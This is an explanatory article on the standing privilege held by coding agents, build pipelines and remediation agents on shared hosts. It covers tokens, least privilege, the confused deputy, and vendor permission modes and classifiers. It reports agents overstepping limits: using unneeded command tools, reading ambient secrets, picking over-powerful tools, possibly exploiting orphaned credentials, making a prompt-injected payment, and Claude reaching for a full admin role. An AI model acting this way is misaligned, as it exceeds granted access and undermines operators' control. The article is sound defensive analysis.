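# Standing privilege of coding, build and remediation agents on shared hosts, and its risks

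## Hosts, credentials and the three kinds of agent

Software companies increasingly leave work to programs that run unattended. A coding agent, a program built around a language model, edits code and runs commands to finish a software task. A build pipeline tests, packages and releases software after each change. A remediation agent diagnoses faults in running services, then repairs them or proposes a repair. All of these programs need permission to change things, and many keep that permission between tasks, which security engineers call standing privilege. Companies often run several such programs on one machine, and what can go wrong there depends mostly on how the computer separates its users and programs.

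### Accounts on a host

A host is one physical or virtual machine, with its operating system, files and accounts. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the hardware. To open a file or send data over a network, a program must send a request to the kernel, which allows or refuses it according to the account the program runs under. Some accounts belong to people, while others, called service accounts, exist only to run programs. A database usually has its own service account, so the kernel can keep it out of the web server's files even though both are on the same disk.

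On Linux, the operating system on most servers, the administrator account is user number 0, or "root". According to *capabilities(7)* in the Linux man-pages, the system's reference manual, a program that runs as root bypasses all of the kernel's permission checks. Root can read and overwrite any file, stop any program, inspect another program's memory, load new code into the kernel and switch off the kernel's audit log. An administrator can also let an ordinary account run only a few named commands as root, such as the one that restarts a particular service.

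Since version 2.2, the Linux kernel has also divided root's power into separate capabilities. An administrator can grant these one at a time, so that an attacker who takes over a program with one or two of them can do less damage than with full root. But some capabilities grant much more power than others. Kernel developers have tied so many checks to CAP_SYS_ADMIN that the manual describes it as "the new root".

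### Containers and virtual machines

Teams that share a host usually want more separation than accounts provide, and containers add some. A container packages a program with the libraries and settings it needs and isolates it from other programs on the host. Docker, whose software made containers popular, does this with two features of the Linux kernel. Namespaces prevent programs in a container from seeing those on the host or in other containers. Control groups limit each container's memory, processor time and disk traffic, so that one container cannot use up what the others need. But all the containers on a host still share its kernel.

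A virtual machine imitates a whole computer. It has a full copy of an operating system, including the kernel, and a supervising program (the hypervisor) lets several virtual machines run on one physical machine. Docker's *Use containers to Build, Share and Run your applications* gives the size of a typical container image, the package from which a container starts, as tens of megabytes, compared with tens of gigabytes for a virtual machine. That difference is probably a large part of why engineers choose containers first. *The Ideal Versus the Real* (2019), a survey of the history of both technologies, finds that real systems of both kinds fall short of the strong isolation that a machine with many tenants should have, and that containers and virtual machines expose different parts of the host to attack.

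Engineers treat containers as disposable. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*, a 2017 bulletin from the US standards institute by Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, describes the usual way to upgrade a program, in which the operator destroys its container and starts a new one from an updated image. Any data worth keeping must therefore be stored outside the container, for instance on a storage volume, which is disk space that outlasts the containers that use it. Automation can replace a deleted container, but deleting a volume also deletes its data, which is lost unless there is a copy elsewhere.

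Permission to start Docker containers can give unrestricted write access to the host's files. Docker's background service, which starts the containers, runs as root unless the administrator opts out, and it can share any host directory with a new container, including the top-level directory that contains all the others. Docker therefore advises that only trusted users should control the service.

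### Credentials, pipelines and dependencies

A program's account determines what it may do on its own host. To act anywhere else, the program needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves an identity to a system and grants that identity's permissions. A token is a long string of characters that a service issues and a program presents with its requests. A copy usually works as well as the original, so anyone who can read the file or setting that holds a token can generally use it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with five other national security agencies, notes that AI agents identify themselves to services and to one another with secret keys or tokens. It adds that attackers can steal these when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them badly.

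Developers first encounter credentials in source control, the system that stores a team's code and the history of every change. Each project keeps its code in its own repository, and a developer's token lets whoever holds it read the code and submit changes in that developer's name.

A submitted change normally starts the build pipeline, or CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery). The pipeline fetches the new code, installs the software it depends on, runs the tests and, if they pass, packages the result and publishes or deploys it. The machine or process that executes these steps is called a runner. Companies can rent runners or supply their own, which are called self-hosted runners. *Self-hosted runners*, a guide from the code-hosting company GitHub, describes two properties that matter on a shared host. A self-hosted runner need not start each job from a clean state, so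 files from one job may still be there when the next begins. An organisation can also set up one runner to process jobs for several repositories.

Most of what a pipeline installs comes from outside the company. A dependency is outside software that a program or tool installs and relies on. Dependencies have their own dependencies, so a project that names a handful may install many more. JavaScript developers get theirs through npm, a public registry and installation tool that GitHub runs. An npm package can include install scripts, which are commands its author wrote to run on the user's machine during installation. These scripts run with the permissions of the account that started the installation.

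Install scripts have legitimate uses. Some compile a package's code for the machine it is being installed on, and others download a large program that the package controls, as the browser-testing tool Playwright does. For years npm ran these scripts automatically, and attackers made heavy use of that. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that, from version 12, npm would run a dependency's install scripts only if the project had approved them, with the approvals listed in a file alongside the project's code. Version 12 came out in July 2026, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026).

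npm version 12 turns install scripts off by default, but older versions with their old settings still run them. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, explains that version 12 skips an unapproved script with a warning and lets the installation succeed. A package that needed compiling may then fail only when a program tries to load it, which gives teams a practical reason to approve scripts. The approval tool lists the command that each script runs, but not which files the script reads or whether it contacts the network. Even without install scripts, a dependency's ordinary code runs when a program loads the package, with that program's permissions.

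Pipelines also publish packages, and may hold a publishing token that lets them release a new version without a person present. GitHub plans to restrict this as well, by stopping npm tokens that bypass two-factor authentication from publishing directly from around January 2027. A person will then have to approve each release made with one.

### Keeping services running

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is Google's term, now used by many other companies, for having software engineers keep software working after release. In Google's *Introduction*, the founder of its SRE team defines it as "what happens when you ask a software engineer to design an operations team". The duties include monitoring, emergency response, capacity planning and managing changes to live systems. Google's SRE teams may spend at most 50% of their time on operational work, such as answering alerts and doing manual tasks.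 They spend most of the rest writing software that makes the manual work unnecessary.

The main argument for automating repairs is speed. People take time to wake up, log in and work out what is wrong. Google reports that engineers who follow a playbook written in advance restore service roughly three times as fast as engineers who improvise, and software that could follow the playbook by itself would save more time. But an automated repair is a change to a live system, and Google attributes roughly 70% of outages to such changes.

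### An ordinary task for each agent

Suppose a company's invoices show the wrong date for customers in some time zones, and a developer describes the fault to a coding agent. The agent searches the repository for the code that prints the date, edits it, runs the tests, reads the failing test and edits the code again. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to one widely used coding agent, describes this as a loop of gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. It adds that the agent can help with anything a person can do from the command line, the text interface through which an engineer can operate nearly everything on a host.

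When the developer accepts the fix, the build pipeline installs the invoice program's dependencies, runs the full set of tests, packages the new version and publishes it. A build agent can do all of this without a language model. Operations engineers used the word "agent" long before language models, for any program that does work on a machine on someone's behalf, and some build systems call their runners agents.

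At three the next morning the invoice service stops responding because its disk is full. A remediation agent receives the alert, reads the logs, traces the problem to old temporary files, deletes them and restarts the service. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells an agent for similar work. AWS (2026) made it generally available in March as DevOps Agent, describing it as a teammate that resolves and prevents incidents, and has since renamed it AWS Ops Agent. The sample repairs that AWS lists are recommendations, such as raising the write capacity of an overloaded database. An agent that carries out repairs needs very different permissions from one that only recommends them.

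### Fixed scripts and models that choose

An engineer can open a fixed script before it runs and see which commands it can issue, though the script may branch (if the tests fail, stop) or call outside code that nobody on the team has read. When a language model chooses the commands, there is no such list to read in advance. The model receives the task and produces a command, the host runs it and returns the output, and the model produces the next command based on everything it has read so far. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that two runs may diverge even when the instructions look identical, because of randomness in the model and differences in the surrounding text.

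For *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) built an agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with five tools, including one for reading files, one for writing files and one for running any command. One test needed only the two file tools, but the agent used the command tool in four of ten runs. A script with no such command in it would never have done so. Ten runs of a single, now rather dated model are weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere.

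Many pipelines now contain both fixed steps and models. A fixed step may run the tests, and a model may then review the change, which is one of the jobs AWS advertises for its Ops Agent. Goel also describes development agents that start a pipeline and then read its logs. In that case, a model chooses when the script runs, but the script runs with the pipeline's permissions, which may be broader than the agent's own.

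### An example host

The following example uses an invented host, a Linux build server that a mid-sized company owns and three of its teams share.

A runner on the server builds software for all three teams under a service account named "ci". The account can start containers, because the builds run inside them, and it holds a token for publishing the company's packages.

One of the developers leaves a coding agent working overnight on the same server. The agent runs under the developer's account and uses the developer's source-control token, so the changes it submits carry the developer's name.

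A remediation agent runs under a third account, "ops". It monitors the server's services and can restart them when they fail. It can also delete storage volumes, a permission an administrator granted to let it free disk space when the server ran short.

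## What standing privilege is and how it differs from temporary and inherited access

Standing privilege is permission to read, change or delete that stays available between tasks. The remediation agent on the example server had standing privilege because it kept its permission to delete storage volumes after the disk shortage had passed.

A permission is available in this sense if the program that holds it could use it without a new grant that a person or another system might refuse. An intruder who takes over the program can also use the permission without a new grant. When a program opens a file, the kernel's check only applies a permission the account already has, so it doesn't count as a new grant. Syteca, which sells access-management software, describes standing privileges as always-on rights that companies assign for convenience, continuity or emergencies, and says they build up in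 administrator and service accounts.

### Power, inheritance, delegation and time

How much an account can do is separate from how long it keeps that power, although engineers often call an account "privileged" because it is powerful, as root is. An administrator who becomes root for ten minutes has high privilege, but it is temporary rather than standing. A monitoring program that can always read one log file has a small amount of standing privilege.

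Ambient authority is permission a program has because of where it runs, so the program doesn't have to name or request it for each action. In Goel's example, an agent runs in a container that also holds cloud credentials, and any command it runs can use them, including one suggested by a file from a stranger. When Goel tested this risk without defences, the agent accessed secrets in its environment in all ten runs. Goel distinguishes this from giving an agent more tools than its job needs, because even an agent with a sensible set of tools gets the credentials from its environment. Ambient authority can also be temporary rather than standing, for example when the container and its credentials are removed after ten minutes.

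With delegated access, one party acts with another's permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, distinguishes explicit delegation, which produces something a system can check, such as a token, from implicit delegation, where the agent infers its permission from an instruction. A developer who asks a coding agent to fix the dates on an invoice delegates implicitly. The request contains a goal but no list of files the agent may change, so in practice the agent can do whatever the developer's account allows. That access is standing if nothing withdraws it once the invoice is fixed.

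Just-in-time access is permission granted for one task and withdrawn when the task ends or a time limit expires. The security company CrowdStrike points out that an approval process that grants access indefinitely only defers the problem of standing privilege.

A time limit also does not restrict what the permission covers. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compares tokens, one of which has an expiry time and names its task but does not restrict the agent's actions or the resources it may act on. Even when a token has such restrictions, they tend to be coarse. Many services issue tokens under a standard called OAuth, and *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a token that lets an agent make bank transfers but cannot limit it to sending $100 to Bob.

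### Least privilege

Most of this is based on least privilege, one of eight design principles for secure systems that Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under it, every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

Their main reason for the principle was that it limits the damage from an accident or error, so it was meant to protect against mistakes as well as attacks. It also makes misuse of a privilege easier to investigate, because fewer programs could have been responsible.

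The principle of least privilege does not mention time, but a job hardly needs a permission that outlasts it. Elsewhere in the paper, Saltzer and Schroeder suggest that passwords could have an expiry date or a maximum number of uses, to limit how long a stolen one stays useful. They also saw that if a file's owner revokes access while someone is using it, letting that person finish may expose sensitive data, but cutting them off may badly disrupt their work. Similarly, if a remediation agent's token expires halfway through a repair, the agent may be unable to restart a service it has stopped.

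### The confused deputy

A program can also do harm with a permission it properly holds. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory. To let it update them, the staff gave it permission to write any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records.

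Users could also tell the compiler where to write debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own and the user's, with no way to indicate which it was using. Its code had been correct until the staff added the permission. Tymshare first let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and authorise its use. (Linux uses the same word for the separate portions of root's power.) The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the output. A user without access to the billing file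 could not give the compiler a capability for that file.

This remedy removes the ambient authority but leaves standing privilege in place, since the compiler could still write to the statistics file at any hour. Short-lived permission would leave the ambient authority in place. If Tymshare had granted the compiler access to the directory only while it ran, the user could still have destroyed the billing records, because the compiler was running at the time.

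Surapani and colleagues argue that AI agents recreate Hardy's problem on a larger scale. An agent may hold its operator's credentials, act for a user and read text from strangers, all in one context. A misleading request can arrive in a document or an email, and a language model's response to it is probabilistic. In their example, a user asks for a summary of the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for payment. A second agent, which never received the task's read-only limit, makes the payment with a valid credential.

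### What a shorter token saves

Suppose the publishing token on the example server is valid for 90 days and the pipeline uses it for 20 minutes a day. The token is available for 2,160 hours, and the pipeline uses it for 30 of them, or about 1.4% of the time. If the company instead issues a new token each day that expires after an hour, tokens are available for a total of 90 hours over the same period, and the pipeline uses them for a third of that time.

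Shorter-lived tokens help most against theft. Someone who copies the 90-day token at a random point in its life can use it for another 45 days on average, unless somebody notices and revokes it. A copied one-hour token lasts another half hour on average. However, an intruder who stays on the server can copy a fresh token every day. The pipeline runs for the same 30 hours with either token, so shorter-lived tokens don't protect against mistakes it makes while running.

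Engineers can also bind a token to a private key that the program must use to sign each request, so a stolen copy of the token is useless without the key. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* reports that one such design passed all eight of its prepared tests, including one with a stolen token and no key. This protects a long-lived token from some thefts, but anyone who controls the program and its key still has the standing permission.

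### Hard cases

A workflow that can request a short-lived token whenever it runs may have standing privilege, even though each token is temporary. If the issuing service grants every request from the workflow, anyone who controls the workflow can use the token's permission whenever they want, so the privilege is effectively standing. Saltzer and Schroeder raised a similar point about file access. To find out whether a user could access a file, one must also check whether that user could change the rules about who may access it.

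An agent can have a standing identity but very little standing privilege if the service can refuse its requests. Surapani and colleagues recommend giving an agent a basic identity that only proves which program it is, and granting it permission to act after a separate check of the user, the policy and the proposed action.

A key left on disk after its agent is switched off is standing privilege, and a particularly bad kind because nobody benefits from it. The service that accepts the key usually isn't notified that the agent has stopped. In NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn that keys and tokens often lie unprotected in settings files and logs, and that an agent pursuing its goal may find such orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access. Switching off an agent therefore has to include revoking its credentials, since deleting the agent's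 program does not stop a copied key from working.

**An approval step enforced only by the agent's own software does not remove standing privilege.** Many coding agents can be set to wait for a person's approval before they run a command. If the agent's own software enforces the wait, it restricts only that software. The account keeps all its permissions, and any other program running under it, such as a dependency's install script, can use them without approval. The privilege would no longer be standing if the service that receives the command required the approval, because the account alone would not be enough.

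If a developer logs in at nine and goes to lunch at noon without logging out, the open session can still be used to make changes, so it counts as standing privilege under the definition until it closes. This case is less clear-cut than the others because people rarely divide their work into clearly bounded tasks, and logging in for every small job would be tiresome. A coding agent that starts inside the session increases the risk because it can use the developer's access while the developer is away. The session's expiry time then limits both the agent's access and the developer's.

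### The case for abolishing it

Security vendors call the absence of standing privilege "zero standing privileges". Syteca credits the term to the research firm Gartner, and One Identity (2025), another vendor, dates Gartner's call to remove standing privileges to 2019. Cloud Security Alliance's *Killing Standing Privileges* (2025) suggests that anyone who could choose only one control to transform cloud security might choose this one. Applied to agents, the argument runs roughly as follows:

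1. An agent needs most of its permissions for only a small part of the time it holds them.
2. For the rest of that time, a permission does nothing for its owner, but an intruder or a faulty program can still use it.
3. A system can grant permission when a task begins and withdraw it when the task ends, at a bearable cost in delay and work.
4. That system refuses requests that no real task justifies, and is harder to take over than the agents it serves.
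5. So organisations should leave their agents with no standing privilege.

The first premise holds for the publishing token but not for every permission. A monitoring agent that reads logs all day uses its permission the whole time, so renewing it daily would have little benefit.

The second has decent support. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. The tests measured excess power during a task, not idle permission between tasks, but they count against the idea that a well-behaved agent will leave spare permissions alone.

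On the third premise, agents may be easier to manage than people. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reset a person's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work. The paper adds that even a highly capable agent cannot misuse a credential it never received. This is true of the withheld credential, but a capable agent may find a different one.

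The fourth premise is the most doubtful. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* warns that the permission a system estimates for a task may be too narrow or too broad. *Beyond OAuth* proposes that a language model translate the task into precise limits once, and that ordinary software then enforce them. Surapani and colleagues object that tasks can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated instruction could ask for wider limits than the user intended. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, the researchers avoid this problem by specifying the permitted actions for each task themselves, which works well in an experiment but less well in a company with thousands of tasks a day.

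### Objections and replies

Repairs are often urgent and happen at night, and a remediation agent loses much of its speed advantage if it has to wake someone for permission. A rule could instead grant access as soon as the monitoring system raises an alert. That works for a full disk, but in a larger outage the system that grants access may also be down. The Cloud Security Alliance accepts that companies will always need some shared privileged accounts for emergencies, and gives recovery from the CrowdStrike outage as an example. A company could reserve those accounts for people and set an alarm to go off whenever someone opens one. The company would then still have some standing privilege, but its agents would have none.

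Another objection to automatic grants is that they restore the old access with an extra step. The Cloud Security Alliance says that most vendors' just-in-time products merely raise an account to a role that already exists, and does not count this as zero standing privilege. Whether the objection holds depends on how much access the grant gives and for how long. If any alert gives the "ops" account its full role, an intruder can get permission to delete volumes just by filling the disk. The intruder would gain almost nothing this way if a disk alert gave the account only fifteen minutes to delete temporary files on one server.

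Harm can also occur within the permitted hour. Deleting a volume may take seconds, and an agent misled by planted text is already in the middle of a task. Time limits don't prevent this, so the permission itself has to be narrower. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a system that gives agents no standing credentials for making changes and ties each temporary credential to a single signed action. An agent approved to delete one volume could not use that approval to delete another, but it could still propose the wrong volume, and the data would be lost if the system approved the proposal.

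This last objection seems right, and it limits the argument. Abolishing standing privilege removes the danger of idle permissions, and a token like the one in the calculation is idle for nearly all of its lifetime. Mistakes and manipulation during a task still need another remedy.

### NIST's work on agent identity

A company cannot easily limit an agent or withdraw its access if its systems cannot distinguish the agent from the person it works for. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents inside organisations. One possible use case is agents in software deployment pipelines.

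The concept paper is largely a list of questions. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment, whether an agent's identity details should be fixed or last only for a task, and how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

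In their August post, which draws on those comments, Fisher and Galluzzo describe most of the problems as old mistakes in a new setting. People share their credentials with agents, issue keys that last too long, grant overly broad access and run agents under their own accounts. They also rely on approval prompts, which users learn to click through. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identity and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. On the example server, the coding agent's changes would then carry the agent's name as well as the developer's, and the company could cut off the agent without locking out the developer. Fisher and Galluzzo aim for "least standing privilege", which is more modest than zero standing privilege, and say that neither this nor just-in-time access is used everywhere yet.

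In September, NIST also published final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October with ten principles for agent identity. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and the system should keep what the agent is permitted to do separate from what it decides to try. Under that principle, it is not enough to rely on an agent to ask before it acts if its account lets it act without asking.

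NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, and plans demonstrations and a practice guide. In November it was still inviting comments through the project's page at its cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies must now use for AI.) The February question about unpredictable actions may be the hardest to settle. Surapani and colleagues note that tokens can already carry detailed limits, but services have no widely adopted vocabulary to describe the purpose a person approved, so they cannot check an agent's request against it.

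## How coding agents, build pipelines and remediation agents get their access

A coding agent usually inherits its access from the person who starts it. A build pipeline uses credentials that a team attached to its repository, sometimes years earlier. A remediation agent uses roles that a cloud administrator assigned to it. Each of these permissions came from someone's decision, but often that decision was about something else, such as logging in to a cloud account.

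### Coding agents and the developer's account

When a developer starts a coding agent from the command line, the operating system runs it under the developer's account. The agent can open any file the developer can, including files from other projects, unless something else restricts it.

The agent also gets a copy of the developer's environment variables, which are named settings that a program passes to the programs it starts, and which often contain tokens. The agent can use any tools the developer has logged in to. A cloud provider's command-line tool typically saves a token in the developer's home directory after a login, and every later command from the same account can use it. An agent that runs this tool acts in the cloud as the developer, without needing a password.

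The coding agent on the example server got its source-control token this way. If the developer had also logged in to the company's cloud account that afternoon to check a bill, the agent would have had that login too, until it expired.

Connectors give the agent access to services beyond the host, such as a ticket system or a shared drive. The user normally authorises a connector once, and the agent can then use it in later tasks. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a connector can label operations as destructive. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks for approval before running an operation with that label. This only helps if whoever wrote the connector labelled its operations correctly.

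### Permission modes

The developer's account sets the outer limit on a coding agent, and the agent's own settings determine how much it does within that limit before it asks. In Claude Code, these settings are called permission modes. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six, of which three matter most here:

- In Manual mode, Claude Code reads files freely but stops for approval before most edits, commands and network requests.
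- In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews the riskier actions in the user's place and blocks those it judges dangerous.
- In bypass mode, nearly everything runs immediately, with no prompt and no classifier.

Of the rest, one automatically approves file edits in the project directory, another only plans, and a third blocks anything the user has not approved in advance.

Users originally had to turn on auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on individual and team plans would start in it from August 14. By November, Anthropic had made it the default for interactive sessions on every plan, both in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. Sessions still start in Manual for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law. So a developer who installs Claude Code today and changes nothing gets an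 agent that runs commands without asking, as long as the classifier allows them.

By default, auto mode's classifier lets the agent use inherited credentials for their obvious purpose. The agent may install the dependencies a project already declares, push changes to the project's main branch, read the file where the project keeps its keys, and send each key to the service it belongs to. The classifier blocks production deployments, new grants of permission and mass deletion in cloud storage. Recent versions also block the agent from reading credentials that belong to the host rather than to the task, a useful distinction on a shared machine.

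The classifier infers what the user wants from the conversation, so it can miss instructions that are no longer there. If a developer writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to fit the model's limits, and Anthropic warns that the instruction stops working if the shortening removes it. A written rule that forbids the action isn't affected by this. Auto mode also lets the agent read files outside the project directory. Claude Code prompts the user about this the first time in an interactive session, but never in an unattended run.

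Bypass mode keeps a few checks. Claude Code still prompts in the terminal before running a command that would delete the whole disk or the user's home directory, and blocks the command if nobody answers within two minutes. Since version 2.1.311, users can switch off this check. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code won't start in bypass mode as root unless it detects that it is in a sandbox, an enclosure that limits which files and network addresses a program can use. Anthropic advises using the mode only in isolated containers or virtual machines.

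Codex relies more on sandboxing. By default, when working locally, it can edit files in the project and run routine commands inside the sandbox, with network access off. It must ask for approval to go beyond those limits. A user can remove the sandbox restrictions by choosing the "danger-full-access" mode, and can also turn approvals off.

A permission mode determines only whether an agent asks before running a command, while a sandbox limits what the command can do, whatever the agent intended. Claude Code has an optional sandbox that works alongside its permission modes.

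### Build pipelines

A build pipeline has no logged-in person whose access it can inherit, so its team has to give it credentials. In a typical arrangement, GitHub gives each job in a pipeline, which it calls a workflow, a repository token when the job starts. The job uses the token to fetch the code and, if the settings permit, to write to the repository, for instance to publish a release or comment on a proposed change. The token expires when the job ends.

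Since 2023, this token has been read-only by default in newly created organisations. Older organisations kept the broader setting unless an administrator changed it. A workflow's file can request write access.

The repository token is little use outside GitHub, so a workflow needs other credentials to publish a package or deploy to a cloud. Teams traditionally save these as secrets in the repository's settings. GitHub hides the secrets on the settings page and passes them to the jobs that name them. Unlike the repository token, which expires when the job ends, a stored secret works until somebody revokes it or it reaches its own expiry date, so it is a clear case of standing privilege.

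Workload identity lets a job access the cloud without a long-lived key in the settings that someone could copy. GitHub issues the job a signed statement of which repository, branch and workflow it belongs to. The job presents this to the cloud provider, which checks the signature, compares the details with a rule an administrator wrote, and returns a temporary credential for a particular role. These temporary credentials can still amount to standing privilege, depending largely on the administrator's rule. If the rule accepts any branch of the repository, everyone who can create a branch can obtain the role.

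A job can also get access from the runner it runs on. GitHub's hosted runners give each job a new virtual machine and discard it afterwards, along with any credential or program the job left behind. A self-hosted runner normally persists between jobs, although a team can configure one to accept a single job and then shut down. A persistent runner has whatever permissions its service account has on the host. On the example server, every job can start containers because the "ci" account can. None of this appears in the workflow file, so a careful reviewer could approve the file without knowing about it.

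#### Adding a model to the workflow

A team can add a step in which a coding agent reads the output of a failed test and proposes a fix, without changing the job's token, secrets, cloud role or runner. But the team probably judged those permissions acceptable because it knew which commands would use them. Write access to the repository is fairly harmless in a job that uses it only to add a version label. If a model chooses the commands in that job, it can use the same access for anything the token allows. Putting the model in a separate job with a read-only token would avoid most of this risk but require some extra configuration.

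Unattended runs of Claude Code start in Manual mode by default. Because nobody is there to give approval, Claude Code denies every action that needs it. A team that wants the agent to do more must approve specific commands in advance, choose auto mode or bypass permission checks altogether. Anthropic recommends an exact list of approved commands for pipelines, and requires teams that bypass the checks to isolate the agent, for example in a container.

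A short list of approved commands can permit more than it appears to. Anthropic's sample configuration for pipelines lets the agent read files and run one command, which runs the project's tests. This access is narrow because the agent can't change the tests. To fix anything, however, the agent also needs permission to edit the project, which lets it change what the test command does. That command can then run any code the agent writes, with the job's permissions.

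Coding agents outside the pipeline can also affect it by editing the workflow file. Claude Code's auto mode classifier blocks a change that would send a secret to a destination that does not already receive it. It also stops the agent from disabling the pipeline's checks or merging a change that no person has approved. A different agent working on the same repository would need its own rules.

### Remediation agents

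Companies usually give a remediation agent its own identity, so an administrator can look up its roles (named sets of permissions in a cloud account). This makes its permissions easier to inspect than a coding agent's. The table compares two remediation products, Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent and AWS's Ops Agent, based on Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, AWS's *What's new* and other documentation from both companies.

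| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS Ops Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading logs and measurements | Comes with every group of resources an administrator assigns | Comes with a read-only role |
| Making changes | Only at the "Privileged" level, or with an administrator's borrowed permission | Off until an administrator registers an action role and enables actions |
| Approval of changes | Depends on the mode of each response plan or task | A person approves every change |
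| Deleting resources | Blocked | Refused, even with approval |

#### Azure's levels and modes

An Azure agent can do nothing without assigned resources. The administrator who creates it chooses between two permission levels. At the Reader level, the agent can view resources, logs and measurements. At the Privileged level, it also gets roles for making changes, which Azure selects based on the resource types it finds.

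Even the Reader level allows some changes. At both levels, Microsoft also assigns a role that lets the agent close alerts and update monitoring settings across a whole subscription, the account-like unit that contains the resource groups. An agent that has dealt with an alert should be able to close it, but the role allows more than that. An agent with Reader access may be able to change how the company is alerted to a server outage, even though it can't restart the server.

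When a Reader agent needs to make a change, it can request temporary use of a person's permissions, a fairly pure form of just-in-time access. Only an administrator of the agent can approve the request, and the agent returns to its own identity when the operation is complete.

A separate setting, the run mode, determines whether the agent asks before using its own permissions. In Review mode the agent proposes a change and waits, and in Autonomous mode it makes the change and reports it afterwards. The agent's general setting defaults to Review, but this applies only when a response plan or scheduled task has no mode of its own, and new plans and tasks default to Autonomous. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, but an administrator who sees "Review" on the settings page and then creates a production response plan without changing its mode gets Autonomous. If the agent is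 at the Privileged level, it can then make changes with nobody watching.

Even in Review mode, Azure SRE Agent's approval buttons cover only operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can send emails, post messages and query outside data sources without this approval, unless the company adds other controls. It can also connect to AWS and Google Cloud, where each cloud's own permissions determine what it can access. Microsoft initially gives Google Cloud connections read access.

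#### AWS's separate action role

AWS separates read access more fully from permission to act. When a customer activates the agent from AWS's support console, AWS creates a role with read-only permissions for investigations. Read access can still be sensitive. In August 2026, AWS began letting customers extend the agent's role to every action in AWS's general read-only policy and to decrypting data.

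In December 2025, AWS advised customers to grant only read-only permissions when writing their own policies for the agent. In August 2026, it introduced "directed actions", which let the agent change resources. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), the policy supplied for these actions, permitted ten named actions in its June version, such as modifying a database instance or updating a service. Eight weeks later, before the release, AWS replaced the list with permission for everything outside nine identity and account services, and for a few actions within them.

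The agent cannot use all the permissions in the new policy at once. Takayama (2026) tested the feature for the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* and quotes AWS's guide, which calls the role a "ceiling" rather than a standing grant. After a person approves an action, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only that action and the resources it involves. AWS also keeps a list of supported actions, and no approval can add to it.

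Takayama first deliberately broke a database's network connection and asked the agent to repair it. The agent found the fault and proposed restoring a deleted firewall rule. The role permitted this, but the action was not on AWS's list, so the agent could not carry it out. In another scenario, the repair needed a new network route. The agent asked for approval, received it and restored the connection.

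AWS's description of the role seems fair, because a person can refuse each change. But the approval step, the temporary credentials and the list of supported actions are all part of AWS's own service. If these controls failed, the June policy would have limited the damage to ten kinds of change, while the August policy would limit it much less. Customers can write their own narrower policy, and any operation outside it then fails even with approval.

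### Why access accumulates

A broad role is easier to set up than a narrow one. To write a narrow role for a remediation agent, an administrator has to predict which repairs it will make, but much of the reason for having the agent is to handle unpredictable faults. AWS may have moved from ten actions to almost everything for this reason, though it does not explain the change. The people who set up these agents also tend to have broad permissions themselves. Microsoft's requirements for Azure SRE Agent include permission to assign roles across a whole subscription, and someone with that permission can grant the agent nearly any access.

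Agents then accumulate permissions as their tasks fail. When an agent lacks a permission, it stops, somebody notices, and the obvious remedy is to grant it. An unnecessary permission causes no errors, so nothing prompts anyone to remove it. The "ops" account got its permission to delete volumes after a task failed without it.

Approval prompts can also lead users to give agents more autonomy, because each prompt feels like a small failure to the user. Claude Code's prompts for shell commands can include an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode. Microsoft suggests that customers watch an agent in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switch the kinds of action they consistently approve to Autonomous. This is sensible advice, but the documentation gives no schedule for switching anything back.

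Sometimes the agent itself tries to get more access than its task needs. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The classifier caught the mismatch. If the attempt had succeeded, it would have left a much broader permission in place than the one requested.

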